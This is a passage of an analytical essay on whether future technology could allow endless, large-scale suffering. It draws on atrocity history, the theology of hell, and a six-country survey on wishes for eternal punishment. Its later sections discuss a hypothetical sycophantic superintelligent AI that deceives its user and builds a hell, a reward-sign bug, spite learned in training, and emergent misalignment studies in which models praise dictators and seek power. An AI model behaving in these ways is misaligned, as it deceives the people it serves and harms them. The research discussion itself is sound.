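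The fading pleasure that sadists show in the laboratory might limit how many people they hurt, and a policeman's revulsion might limit how many he shoots. Neither limit applies to an institution that can replace its staff or change its methods. Althaus and his co-authors note that the pilots of the Enola Gay, the plane that bombed Hiroshima, probably could not have killed the city's civilians by hand. Someone running a digital prison would be even further removed from his victims, since he could start a million minds without seeing any of them.

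An institution still needs someone who wants the result. Himmler and Stalin had to want a great many people gone, though they did not need to enjoy individual deaths. So the number of victims depended on what a few leaders wanted and why.

### What the regimes wanted

Althaus and his co-authors count only intentional deaths because they think these reveal terminal preferences, meaning what people want for its own sake. But an intention to kill is weak evidence of a terminal preference. A general in the First World War intended to kill enemy soldiers but would gladly have accepted their surrender. Their list of intentional deaths includes that war and the Congo, where the killing served geopolitical and commercial aims.

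The fanatical regimes had practical aims too. Order No. 00447 divided people into those the state would kill and those it would imprison and put to work. Historians often attribute the Terror to Stalin's fear that hostile groups would help an invader in a coming war. Leader Maynard similarly attributes mass killing to what he calls "radicalized security politics", in which leaders treat whole populations as threats. Someone who kills out of fear wants no more victims once he feels safe, although a paranoid ruler may never feel safe.

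Killing also ends the victim's suffering. A regime that wanted its enemies to suffer for as long as possible would have had a reason to keep them alive, but the regimes with the highest death tolls killed millions of people quickly. They may have killed because prisons need guards and food, and they might have chosen endless torment if it had taken few resources. No historical regime had that option, so we cannot infer from the death tolls what it would have done.

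North Korea shows how much suffering a death toll can leave out. Its government has caused a few hundred thousand deaths in recent decades, far fewer than any of the ten worst atrocities, but most of its 26 million people live in misery. Much of that misery helps the regime keep control or results from officials' indifference, so it is poor evidence that the regime wants people to suffer.

Althaus and his co-authors find a better argument in the history of torture. They accept that the Nazi camps, the Gulag, Mao's labour camps and the Khmer Rouge prison S-21 used torture to frighten people, extract information and keep control, but argue that the suffering often seemed to exceed what those purposes required, which suggests that the perpetrators also wanted to punish.

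Ideologies have plausibly carried cruelty beyond personal enemies, but it is hard to know how much torture a regime needed to achieve its aims. During the Great Purge, Soviet police tortured hundreds of thousands of people into confessing to invented treason and then executed them. Although the victims were going to die anyway, their signed confessions justified the arrests, protected the interrogators and supplied the names of more suspects. Some of the remaining cruelty may have come from individual guards who enjoyed it, or from neglect. Better evidence of a wish to punish would be systematic torture, ordered from above and kept secret, of prisoners who had nothing to reveal and whom the regime had already decided to kill.

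Even if retribution added to the suffering, it may have affected how badly victims were treated more than how many there were. In the Great Terror, quotas and officials' requests set the number of victims. An interrogator who hated "wreckers" might beat a prisoner for longer than he needed to without wanting there to be more wreckers.

Advanced technology could separate these motives. A regime that wanted digital opponents gone could delete them, and one that wanted labour could run minds that were content to work. Torture might still be useful as a threat, but the other practical reasons for cruelty would weaken, and the wish to punish would matter more. The survey on eternal punishment by Althaus and his co-authors is more direct evidence of that wish than the death tolls.

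### Conquest and imbalances of power

One reader who commented on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* doubted that ideology was the main problem. He argued that the Mongols did not think their enemies were evil and simply wanted an empire, so abolishing fanaticism would have prevented the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. He compared ideology to a little man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. He thought the worst atrocities, including the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism, happened because one side was far stronger than the other. He would therefore spread power more widely, so that potential victims could fight back.

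The authors replied that Genghis Khan may have had religious motives, since some scholars think he came to believe the sky god Tengri had destined him to rule. The reader found this weak because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. The authors also argued that preventing or softening eight of the ten worst recent atrocities would be a good result for a wand. On power, they answered that wars are more likely between rivals of similar strength, and that the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States dominated the world, were unusually peaceful.

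That example concerns war between states more than the treatment of people who cannot defend themselves. The Rwandan genocide took place in the same period, in 1994. The victims of Stalin and the Khmer Rouge were mostly unarmed citizens facing their own governments, an extremely unequal conflict. The reader seems to be right on this point, because large-scale cruelty has usually needed victims who could not resist.

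The most relevant reply to the reader was to ask why a pure conqueror would want anyone to suffer extremely or forever, and to add that such a conqueror would be more open to compromise than a fanatic. A conqueror who massacres one city to frighten the next has little reason to continue once both have surrendered, because living subjects pay taxes. The reader himself blamed ideology for the Great Purge, which he called "utterly useless and self-destructive".

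Both explanations fit the idea that the number of victims depends on the resources people control and the share they spend on cruelty. An imbalance of power gives one side the resources and leaves the other unable to resist. Ideology can increase the share spent on cruelty and keep it high after the enemy has surrendered, but fanatics can hurt few people without power. A powerful ruler who isn't a fanatic may still kill millions, as Leopold's agents did in the Congo, but he would be unlikely to keep spending resources on making people suffer once their suffering stopped being useful to him.

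## Would people who believe in endless punishment inflict it themselves?

Religious belief offers evidence about endless punishment that history cannot, since no past regime could make its enemies suffer forever. Many Christians and Muslims believe that God punishes wrongdoers with extreme suffering that never ends, and according to some of their texts, most of humanity is condemned. Hell is probably the best-known idea of punishment with no limit on its length and almost none on the number of people punished. The belief is relevant here if people who approve of God inflicting that punishment would also inflict it themselves, given the technology.

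### Hell in scripture and theology

In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus warns that people who neglected the needy will go into eternal punishment. In the Book of Revelation, everyone whose name is missing from the book of life goes into a lake of fire. Some of the imagery of hell, such as the worm that never dies and the fire that never goes out, comes from the end of Isaiah, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell*. The bodies in Isaiah are dead, which suggests destruction more than torment and has given Christians some room for milder readings.

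The condemned in the Quran clearly feel the fire, since in verse 4:56 (4:55 in some translations) God promises to replace disbelievers' skins whenever they burn away, so that the pain continues. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also cites two hadiths, or reported sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, from the collection that Sunni Muslims rank second in authority to the Quran. In one, there are about 100 people in hell for each person in paradise, and in the other about 1,000. If either ratio held for the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far, about 99 billion or more would be in hell.

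Hinduism and Buddhism have a counterpart to hell, called Naraka, but souls leave it once they have worked off their bad karma. Their suffering there is also a natural consequence of what they did, rather than something a judge wants.

Augustine, the most influential theologian of the early Western church, believed in a literal lake of fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought*, he defended endless torment as pure retribution. He claimed that the damned deserve it, not that it would correct sinners, deter others or protect the innocent. He needed a miracle to explain how living bodies could burn without burning up. In the Quran, God solves the same problem by replacing the skins of the damned as they burn. Someone who wanted to torment a mind running on a computer would need no miracle, because the pain would not damage the hardware.

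The essay on fanaticism quotes Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, as writing that the blessed in heaven "will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked" in hell, and that they see it so that their own happiness may be more delightful. Both remarks are in the supplement to his *Summa Theologica*, which editors compiled from his earlier commentary on a theology textbook. But the quotation joins two separate articles and omits a distinction that his view depends on.

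*The relations of the saints towards the damned*, the full question on New Advent, has three parts. Aquinas thinks the blessed see the damned, because people know a thing better when they can compare it with its opposite. He thinks they feel no pity, because to pity someone is to wish his misery would end, and nobody can rightly wish that once divine justice has made it permanent. He also thinks they rejoice in the punishment, but only indirectly. Their joy comes directly from God's justice and their own escape, since enjoying another person's suffering as such would be hatred, which the blessed do not feel.

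Aquinas's blessed are therefore not sadists in the narrow sense, and most of their joy would not grow with the number of the damned. Relief at one's own escape gives nobody a reason to want more people in hell, and the blessed would need only a few damned souls to compare themselves with. His argument against pity is more dangerous, because pity might stop a tormentor. But the argument covers only those who can no longer be saved. He thinks good people rightly pity living sinners, who can still repent. A prisoner in a hell built by humans could presumably still repent, so by Aquinas's reasoning his jailers ought to pity him.

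### An infinite offence

If punishment must be proportionate to the wrong, a human crime would seem to deserve only a limited amount. Anselm of Canterbury, writing at the end of the eleventh century, gave the classic reason for thinking that it could deserve unlimited punishment. He imagines that God has forbidden you to look in a certain direction, although it seems to you that looking would save all of creation from destruction. If you look, he argues, you have sinned so gravely that you could never make up for it.

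The argument assumes that an offence is serious in proportion to the greatness of the one it offends. God is infinitely great, so the slightest offence against him is infinitely serious. If punishment must match the seriousness of the offence, no finite amount of suffering is enough. The sinner must therefore suffer forever, or at least lose his happiness forever, unless someone else makes amends for him.

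Anselm keeps the rule of proportionality but removes the limit it normally sets on each person's punishment. Augustine had already removed most of the limit on the number of guilty people. He thought everyone inherits guilt for Adam's sin, so even infants deserve condemnation, although he suggested that unbaptised infants would receive the mildest condemnation. Someone who accepted both views and appointed himself judge would have no reason to limit the number of victims or the length of their sentences.

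Many philosophers who accept retribution reject Anselm's argument. Marilyn McCord Adams and Jonathan Kvanvig object that guilt depends on the offender as well as on the one he offends, including whether he knew he was breaking a command, how well he understood it and how far he could control himself. Many Augustinians seem to concede this when they say Adam's sin was especially bad because he had advantages his descendants lack. If some sins against God are worse than others, God's greatness alone cannot determine how serious a sin is.

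Adams also asks how a finite being who acts in ignorance and confusion could deserve an infinite penalty. The encyclopedia entry *Heaven and Hell, Doctrines of* notes that even Hitler did only finite harm, so a punishment that fitted his crimes would eventually end. If every sin deserved the loss of all happiness forever, judges could not fit lesser punishments to lesser crimes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a king who executes jaywalkers as well as murderers and tries to be fair by giving the jaywalkers a gentler death.

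Some defenders of hell reply that the damned go on sinning, so each day's punishment is for a new offence. This avoids the claim that any single offence is infinitely serious, but it would be dangerous if human punishers adopted it. A digital prisoner who cursed his captors every day would earn a new sentence every day, and a punisher who believed in strict proportionality might never release him.

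George MacDonald, a Victorian writer, rejected retribution altogether. He thought suffering could not make up for sin, because it repairs none of the harm and reconciles nobody. If he was right, a punisher who insists that a wrongdoer must suffer until the sin is made up for will never reach that point.

A secular fanatic could adapt Anselm's argument by putting a nation, a party or a leader in God's place. If he regards the cause as infinitely valuable, he can regard any insult to it as infinitely serious. Adams's objection is unlikely to trouble someone who already thinks dissent proves guilt.

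### Doctrines that would not lead to endless torment

Many Christians do not believe in endless torment. Annihilationists think that the damned eventually cease to exist, perhaps after a period of suffering. Others hold a free-will view, in which God lets people reject him and hell results from their choice. C. S. Lewis wrote that the doors of hell "are locked on the inside". Universalists think that everyone will be reconciled with God in the end, though many expect some people to suffer for a time first. A church council condemned universalism in 553, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this committed the church only to a permanent division between the saved and the lost, not to conscious torment.

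A believer's doctrine should affect what he would build if he tried to copy hell. An annihilationist would delete his enemies, and a universalist would punish them for a limited time. On the free-will view, the damned choose to stay in hell, so imprisoning people against their will would copy little of it. Many theologians also take the fire to be a metaphor for despair at losing God, which an engineer could not produce with electricity alone. The risk therefore comes mainly from people who believe that hell is a literal, endless and deserved punishment.

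Popular belief may be closer to that version than theology is. Many Christians think that good people go to heaven as a reward and bad people go to hell as a punishment. Nearly all Christian theologians consider this too simple.

### How many people believe in hell

Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025), in *Religious and spiritual beliefs*, report that 55% of American adults believed in hell in 2023–24. The question described a place where "people who have led bad lives, and die without being sorry, are eternally punished". Belief was most common among evangelical Protestants (82%), members of historically Black Protestant churches (81%) and Muslims (77%). It was lower among Catholics (69%) and much lower among people without a religion (25%) and Jews (22%).

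Belief in hell among Americans as a whole fell from 71% in 2001 to 59% about two decades later in Gallup polls, according to Christian Today's *Belief in God, angels, Heaven, Hell and devil hit record lows*. The figure also depends on the question. In Verasight's *Many Americans think heaven or hell follows death* (2026), 44% chose heaven or hell when asked what happens after death and given four other options, including reincarnation and ceasing to exist.

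These polls measure belief in hell, and a person can believe in hell while wishing that nobody had to go there. Smith and colleagues also described hell as a punishment only for people who are not sorry. Believers who take that condition seriously expect God to forgive a murderer who repents, so they could not consistently want a human-made hell that still held him.

### The six-country survey

Althaus and his co-authors asked people whether they wanted endless punishment. They surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who passed their screening. Respondents rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if hell did not exist, or stopped existing, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The second was that they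 would create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever" if they could. The third was that the world should have such a system.

Two further questions tested whether people meant what they said. One asked how long the most evil people should experience unbearable pain, with eleven options from "Not at all" to "Forever". The other asked what proportion of all people deserve unbearable pain forever, with a slider from 0% to 100%. Althaus and his co-authors called a response "consistent and concerning" if the person agreed with a statement (5 or more out of 7), chose "Forever" and set the slider to at least 1%.

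The table shows the share who agreed with each statement and the share who met the stricter test. Pakistan is in the higher group on agreement but in the lower group on the stricter test.

| Statement | Agreed: US and UK | Agreed: China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Consistent and concerning: US, UK, Pakistan | Consistent and concerning: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it does not exist | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
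| The world should have a system of endless pain | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The stricter test excludes most of the Pakistani respondents who agreed that people should create hell. About 51% of the sample agreed, but only 25% agreed and chose "Forever", and only 10.5% did both and set the slider to 1% or more. More than half of those who wanted hell and endless pain therefore put the share who deserve it at less than 1%.

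Some of these people were probably careless, but others may have been consistent. Someone who wanted endless torment for Hitler and a few thousand others would have to put the slider at or near zero, because 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, roughly seven times the number now in prison. So the test identifies people who want hell for very many but misses some who want it for only a few. Those people could also do enormous harm in a future where copies of people are easy to make and sentences can be endless.

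On the slider question alone, more than half of all respondents answered 1% or more, and a quarter answered 7% or more. This conflicts with the same authors' claim that most people want to punish only a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers. Because the answers are percentages, the numbers they imply would also grow with the population, and 1% of Newberry's 140 trillion digital minds would be 1.4 trillion.

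People who wanted to create hell also tended to score higher on a sadism questionnaire (a rank correlation of 0.25). Althaus and his co-authors chose that questionnaire because it has no items about people deserving to suffer. Wanting to create hell also correlated with agreement with statements meant to detect fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). The correlation was highest for the statement that society should always uphold the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree. It was 0.32 for the statement that some people, texts or traditions provide absolute truths that nobody should doubt.

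Even a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in people's rankings. It could also arise partly because some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, since the fanaticism items also asked people to agree with statements. At most, the correlations show that fanatics and sadists are somewhat more likely to endorse human-made hells, and that many people who are neither also endorse them.

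### Careless answers

Althaus and his co-authors paid people to complete the survey online, through Prolific in the US and UK and through Positly in the other four countries. Paid respondents earn more per hour if they hurry. The researchers kept only those who passed two attention checks, said they had answered this part with complete honesty, and gave a plausible age. They also added each person's slider answer to an earlier answer about the share of people who deserve extremely happy lives, and excluded anyone whose total exceeded 110%. The extra ten points allowed for arithmetic mistakes.

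The screen removed about two thirds of the respondents overall and 87% of those in Pakistan. If the six countries had contributed equal numbers, about 67 Pakistanis would have remained, and the 10.5% who met the strict test would have been seven people. People who pass such checks may also differ from the rest of the population in education or patience, so screening doesn't necessarily make the sample more representative.

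Random clicking alone cannot explain the results. Someone answering at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven, choose "Forever" one time in eleven, and nearly always put the slider at 1% or more. They would therefore meet the strict test about 4% of the time, which is lower than every figure in the table.

Including people who had failed the attention checks made little difference to the share meeting the strict test. A stricter sample of 748 included only people who were fluent in the survey's language, whose two shares added up to no more than 100%, and whose written answers showed that they had engaged with the survey. The results were similar, though somewhat less punitive.

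The screening changed other answers much more. Before it, the most punitive quarter of Chinese respondents thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. After it, the most punitive quarter thought that at least 10% did, so the first figure was mostly noise.

A more serious worry is that people read the questions carefully enough to pass a check but answered a simpler question. Althaus and his co-authors suspect that many respondents took the statements to mean "Evil people: Yay or boo?" and answered to express strong disapproval. The question on duration made this more likely, because it was about the most evil people and its scale ended with "Forever". That option was one step beyond "Millions of years", although the difference in suffering is infinite. Someone who wanted only to condemn evil people as strongly as possible would choose it, just as nearly half the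 French respondents in the survey on theft and tax evasion chose the highest severity.

Some respondents may have wanted hell as a threat to deter people from doing evil, rather than because they wanted the wicked to suffer. Professional translators worked on the survey, but words such as "evil" and "deserving" may still mean different things in Turkish, Arabic and Chinese.

### False positives in surveys of rare opinions

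Pollsters know that small shares of extreme answers are unreliable. In a 2022 experiment, the Pew Research Center asked people in an opt-in online sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said yes, though the true share is close to zero. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same statement to a panel it had recruited at random, 3% of that age group agreed.

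These errors arise because many more people could express a rare opinion by mistake than hold it. If 1% of a population truly wants endless torment for others and 5% of the remaining 99% mistakenly say they do, about 6% of respondents will say they want it, and five in six of those answers will be mistakes.

The political scientist Sean Westwood and his colleagues found a similar problem in research on political violence. In 2022 they reported that earlier estimates of American support for partisan violence had a median of 18.5%. When they asked about more specific acts and accounted for inattentive respondents, the median fell to 2.9%.

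A correction of the same size would reduce the 11–14% of respondents in the US, UK and Pakistan who consistently wanted to create hell to about 2%. The right correction is probably smaller, because Althaus and his co-authors had already screened out inattentive people and required three matching answers. It could also be larger, because a question about creating hell is further from people's experience than one about political violence. Even 1% of American adults would be more than 2 million people, although few of them would ever have the power to act on that wish.

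The survey is therefore decent evidence that the wish for endless punishment is not vanishingly rare, but it is a poor guide to how common the wish is. It is even weaker as a comparison between countries, because it used different platforms in different countries. On Prolific, 39% of American respondents were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in an American sample from Positly. The Positly figure is much closer to that in representative surveys.

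### From belief to a human-made hell

Most people who believe in hell think it already exists, so they have little reason to create one. Althaus and his co-authors suggest three ways a believer might come to do so anyway.

A fanatic might try to make scripture come true. Some Christian Zionists support Israel's territorial expansion because they think it will fulfil prophecy. ISIS prized the small Syrian town of Dabiq because a hadith names it as the site of an apocalyptic battle. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently acted partly to make predictions in the Torah come true. A believer like this with advanced technology might see building heaven and hell as an act of faith.

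These examples concern prophecies about events on Earth, which people expect humans to bring about. Hell is different because believers expect it after death and do not expect to help run it. A fanatic who is certain that God will punish his enemies forever also has no need to do so himself, so certainty, which makes fanatics dangerous in other ways, might restrain them here. Someone may be more likely to build a hell if he has begun to doubt that God will punish his enemies, or if he thinks the scriptures describe a future hell that the faithful must construct.

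The paper's second route does not require the believer to make such a decision. It involves a superintelligent AI that serves a religious fanatic and is so sycophantic that it tries to give him the world he expects. The AI might build a paradise that matched his scriptures and let him think that God had made it. If he expected to see the damned from paradise, as readers of Aquinas might, the AI might then create a hell to meet that expectation.

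Any of these steps might not happen, and the last is particularly doubtful. An AI that would deceive its user about who made hell would presumably also deceive him about what was in it. It could show him convincing images of the damned without creating any mind that suffered, and he would be equally satisfied. The AI would need real victims only if it had some reason to make his beliefs true, not just make them seem true. Althaus and his co-authors do have this stronger case in mind, in which the AI reshapes reality to prove its user right. But an AI with that aim should refuse to pretend that God built hell, since that would leave one of the user's beliefs false.

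Their third route is a new or unusual interpretation. Few religious movements have kept their founders' doctrines unchanged, and believers will have to decide what their texts imply about uploaded minds and artificial intelligence. If one in a million of the 4.4 billion Christians and Muslims accepted an interpretation, it would have 4,400 adherents. A powerful person could also found his own religion. Sadists might join or start such a movement because it let them think of their cruelty as obedience.

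Of the three routes, this one seems to me the hardest to rule out, because it does not depend on any particular technology or on a chain of unlikely decisions. But the sect would have to gain control of large resources, and a movement that openly planned to torment everyone else would have many enemies. In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, societies run digital hells for political and economic reasons as well as religious ones, and the hells provoke a war.

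### Judgment belongs to God

The main theological objection to a human-made hell is that Christians and Muslims believe God alone created hell and God alone judges. Most believers would therefore consider building one a blasphemous claim to his authority. Althaus and his co-authors accept this, and they know of no serious theologian who has advocated creating hells by technology. They expect the danger to come from confusion or wilful misreading rather than from orthodox belief.

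The eighteenth-century American preacher Jonathan Edwards gave another reason for restraint. He thought that God hates the damned and that the saints in heaven will know it, but that Christians must love even the wicked during this life, because nobody yet knows whom God loves. A follower of Edwards would therefore think it wrong for humans to inflict endless punishment, even while believing that God does.

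Psychologists have some evidence that leaving judgment to God makes people less punitive. In 2012 Kristin Laurin and her colleagues reported experiments in which people who believed in a powerful God who intervenes in the world were less willing to punish wrongdoers themselves. The punishments were small and the participants were not fanatics, but the result fits the idea that people who believe in hell can leave the punishment to God.

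In early 2015 ISIS burned a captured Jordanian pilot, Muath al-Kasasbeh, alive in a cage. Muslim scholars in many countries condemned the killing, and many cited a hadith in which the Prophet says that only God may punish with fire. ISIS clerics had anticipated this objection in a ruling that justified the burning, where they interpreted the hadith as a call for humility rather than a prohibition. Even a rule this explicit against imitating God's punishment did not stop people who had the power and the wish to break it, though it helped isolate them from other Muslims.

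Some believers seem to have tried to send people to the hell they thought God had already prepared. Former prisoners have testified that guards in Iranian prisons in the 1980s raped young women before their execution because the guards believed that virgins would go to heaven. If the testimony is accurate, the guards wanted the women to suffer forever and acted on that wish. Such cruelty leads to endless torment only if the guards were right about the afterlife, but it shows that a person can leave eternal punishment to God and still want to choose who receives it.

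The theological objection therefore seems strong for ordinary believers and weak for fanatics. It should make human-made hells much rarer than the survey answers suggest, at least among religious people, and it would make it hard for a fanatic to recruit mainstream believers. But it is not a reliable restraint on someone who already controls a state and believes he is the instrument of God's will.

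### Endless punishment without God

People who do not believe in God cannot leave punishment to him, and this affects how to read the survey. Its statement about creating hell begins with the condition that hell does not exist. Muslims and evangelical Christians have to imagine that condition, and by agreeing they may mean that God is right to punish. Atheists already believe that hell does not exist, so those who agree are saying that people should create it now.

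Althaus and his co-authors conclude from the survey that extreme retributive intuitions may not be uncommon among atheists and agnostics. China, where most respondents were atheists or agnostics, was in the higher group, and Pakistan, where most were Muslims, was in the lower one. Belief in God had no simple relationship with the wish to create hell across these six countries, though the problems with the samples make this weak evidence.

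Robert Sapolsky, a neuroscientist known for his sympathetic account of human violence, opens his book *Behave* with a fantasy about what he would do to Hitler. He imagines paralysing and blinding him, keeping him alive on a respirator and giving him a cancer, until every moment feels like an eternity in the fires of hell. He is adamant that he would never want to act on it. He rejects it partly because of what he knows about the causes of human behaviour, and someone with the same feelings but a different view of those causes might not.

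A secular regime could justify endless punishment politically, for traitors or counter-revolutionaries. It would lack the religious picture of eternity, which makes endless torment easy to imagine and lends it authority. Past secular regimes promised a better world on Earth but did not promise that their enemies would suffer forever. But a secular regime would also lack the rule that only God may judge, and it would have no doctrine of mercy for critics to quote against it.

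Today, anyone who wanted to build a system of endless pain would have to raise money, recruit staff and keep to the plan for years, and most people who endorse endless punishment in a survey would lose interest long before they finished. Althaus and his co-authors point out that a sufficiently powerful AI could remove these obstacles. If it asked people what they wanted and then carried out their answers, inflicting endless punishment would take no more effort or reflection than answering a survey question does now. Sapolsky's fantasy was harmless because he had time to reconsider it and because writing it down did not make it happen.

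## Could there be minds whose wish for suffering never runs out?

The students who ground up bugs, the policemen at Józefów and the survey respondents who said they would create hell all had brains shaped by evolution. Any limits on their cruelty may be specific to such brains. A mind designed from scratch, or a copied and edited human mind, might not have them.

### What satiation is for

Brauner and Grosse-Holz describe fullness and boredom as protection against chasing one reward forever. An animal has many needs but only one body, and these feelings also make it switch between those needs. A deer that is full of grass goes off to drink, sleep or look for a mate.

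Pain was under less evolutionary pressure to fade than pleasure. A deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal gains it nearly as much, so animals evolved to put avoiding such injuries above almost everything else. Pain also tends to be brief, because animals move away from its source, so it has to be intense to teach as much as a long pleasure does. This difference may matter for human cruelty, since a sadist's enjoyment should fade like other pleasures, whereas someone constantly irritated that an enemy is unpunished has a motive more like pain, which may last as long as its cause.

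Designed minds face none of these pressures. A designer can use a timetable to divide a machine's time between tasks, without giving it a feeling of having had enough. Some designers might still build in something like boredom, because a system that repeats one rewarding action forever learns nothing new. Designed minds could therefore become satiated, but nothing guarantees that they will.

A copied human mind would start with the original's capacity for boredom, but someone who understood the mind well enough could weaken or remove that capacity. Editing might not even be necessary. If a sadist grew tired of cruelty after a week, anyone with a copy saved at the start of the week could restore it, and the restored sadist would be as eager as before. The same would be true of each of a million restored copies. Serial killers and laboratory sadists carry their memories and moods forward, so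 evidence about them would be of little use for predicting the behavior of a mind that somebody kept resetting.

### Intelligence and goals

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. This claim, which he called the orthogonality thesis, challenges the common expectation that a mind clever enough to run a solar system would see that cruelty is pointless. Bostrom treats intelligence as skill in finding means to ends. A doctor and a torturer can both use a thorough knowledge of pain, and that knowledge alone does not make either of them want to relieve pain or cause it.

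Some moral philosophers think that anyone who fully understood what agony is like would have a reason to prevent it and be moved by that reason. If they are right, a superintelligent sadist could not exist for long. Laboratory evidence gives this view little support, since sadistic participants enjoyed hurting someone more when they believed the person had really suffered. But reading that a stranger has a migraine does not give a student a full understanding of agony.

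The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, not how likely they are. If a mind with an unlimited wish for suffering existed and valued each victim's suffering equally, it would behave unlike any tyrant in history and resemble the agent in the four-agent model that spent almost everything on cruelty once it was rich.

A mind whose wish for suffering never ran out might be extremely patient. One critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz points out that a superintelligent sadist may care about suffering in the long term, just as a paperclip maximiser would care about paperclips. If the sadist's resources grew by 2% a year, one unit invested for a thousand years would become about 400 million. An agent that gave future victims the same weight as present ones would therefore put off nearly all its cruelty until growth slowed or it risked losing what it had. Until then it would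 look like an ambitious investor, and nobody could infer its goal from the number of its victims.

An agent that valued victims in strict proportion to their number would accept long odds for a large enough gain. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, so a one-in-a-million chance of controlling all of them is worth 100,000 stars on average. The agent would prefer that chance to the certainty of controlling one star, whereas most human rulers would take the one star. It would be harder to appease than a human tyrant, but also more likely to lose everything.

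A wish for suffering can be endless and still weaken as victims are added. If the value an agent gets from cruelty grows logarithmically with the number of victims, it always wants another victim but cares very little about the billionth. So removing boredom from a mind would not by itself make it scope-sensitive.

### A reversed objective

Developers train many AI systems to get a high score, so an error that reverses the sign of the score trains the system to do whatever scores worst. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a report from OpenAI, describes such a case. The researchers were training a language model to write passages that human raters liked when a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for straying from natural language, so the model kept writing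 fluently. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training when something goes wrong.

The reversed model produced obscenity because raters had marked obscenity lowest. The effect of a reversal depends on what the score measures. If the score counts satisfied customers, its lowest value is zero, and a system that minimised it could stop once no customer was satisfied. If the score adds up the welfare of every mind and counts misery as negative, it has no lowest value, because one more miserable mind always reduces it. Only reversing this second kind of score would create an unlimited wish for suffering, and no developer is known to train a system on such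 a score.

Smaller reversals are common. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, treat reversed labels as a widespread problem in the human feedback that developers collect. Random errors weaken the signal but reverse it only if they affect more than half of the comparisons. In Xu and colleagues' model, however, some comparisons are more likely to flip than others, so a system could learn the wrong preference on one subject and the right one elsewhere.

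### Training that rewards spite

Training could also produce spite without any error in the code. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, describes several ways this could happen. If agents compete and only the highest scorer survives, an agent can gain as much by harming a rival as by improving its own score. A reputation for spite can also help an agent, because others may give way if they believe it will fight no matter what it loses. A system that imitates people may learn spite from those who retaliate even when they gain nothing.

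A tendency to punish excessively could also survive training if agents never had to act on it. Suppose a group of agents cooperates because each would retaliate for ever against a cheat. If nobody cheats during training, nobody retaliates, so training never penalises the threat for being too harsh. An agent might then carry out the threat the first time someone cheats in the real world.

Macé and colleagues focus on preferences because they expect them to last longer than a system's other features, since agents generally have reason to protect their own goals. They suggest rewarding agents for absolute performance rather than for beating others, and filtering vengeful examples out of training data. They are not confident that these measures would work on a system whose goals had already gone wrong. They also observe that a general wish to do great harm to others is rare in humans, whereas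 a wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere.

Competitive spite is far from an unlimited wish for suffering. An agent that wants to come first is satisfied once its rivals have less than it does, and it has no reason to create more rivals. It also need not want its rivals to suffer, because deleting a rival would frustrate most of what the rival wanted. Spite could lead to an astronomical number of victims only if it broadened into a wish to have as many minds as possible to thwart.

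### A cruel owner

Somebody might also want a machine that desires suffering for its own sake, but a prudent sadist should prefer an obedient one with no wishes of its own. The obedient machine could supply his victims, and the cruelty would end when he stopped giving orders. He would not have that control over a machine that wanted suffering, which would also compete with him for resources and might one day torment him.

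A fanatic might choose differently. If he feared that his successors would pardon his enemies, he might want a system that would keep punishing them after his death, and he would build it because it could never be satisfied. He would probably want it to punish a particular category of people. A system limited to that category would still be dangerous if it could copy those people or decide for itself who belonged.

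### Broad harm from narrow training

Spite, callousness and sadism tend to go together in people, and a comment on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that they might in AI systems too. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they trained a model further on computer code with security flaws, and it began to behave badly on subjects unrelated to programming, which they call emergent misalignment.

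According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), training a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code made it praise dictators and recommend crimes. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of responses to eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% of responses to 48 questions chosen in advance. The broad effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code itself cannot explain the change. One theory is that the model treats harmful work as evidence about the kind of character it is supposed to be and then answers other questions as that character would.

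*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this theory with an experiment on the model's internal activity. Broad misalignment depended on a pattern of this activity that was present before the harmful training. The model did not become broadly misaligned when the researchers kept the pattern out during training, and adding it to the original model produced misalignment.

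In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers also tried to measure "evil" as a character trait by asking models whether they were good or evil, harmless or harmful, and honest or dishonest. Models trained on bad answers to trivia questions rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average, compared with 0.36 for models trained on insecure code. When the researchers asked about the models' goals in a world without rules, some answers were hostile to humans and described seeking power.

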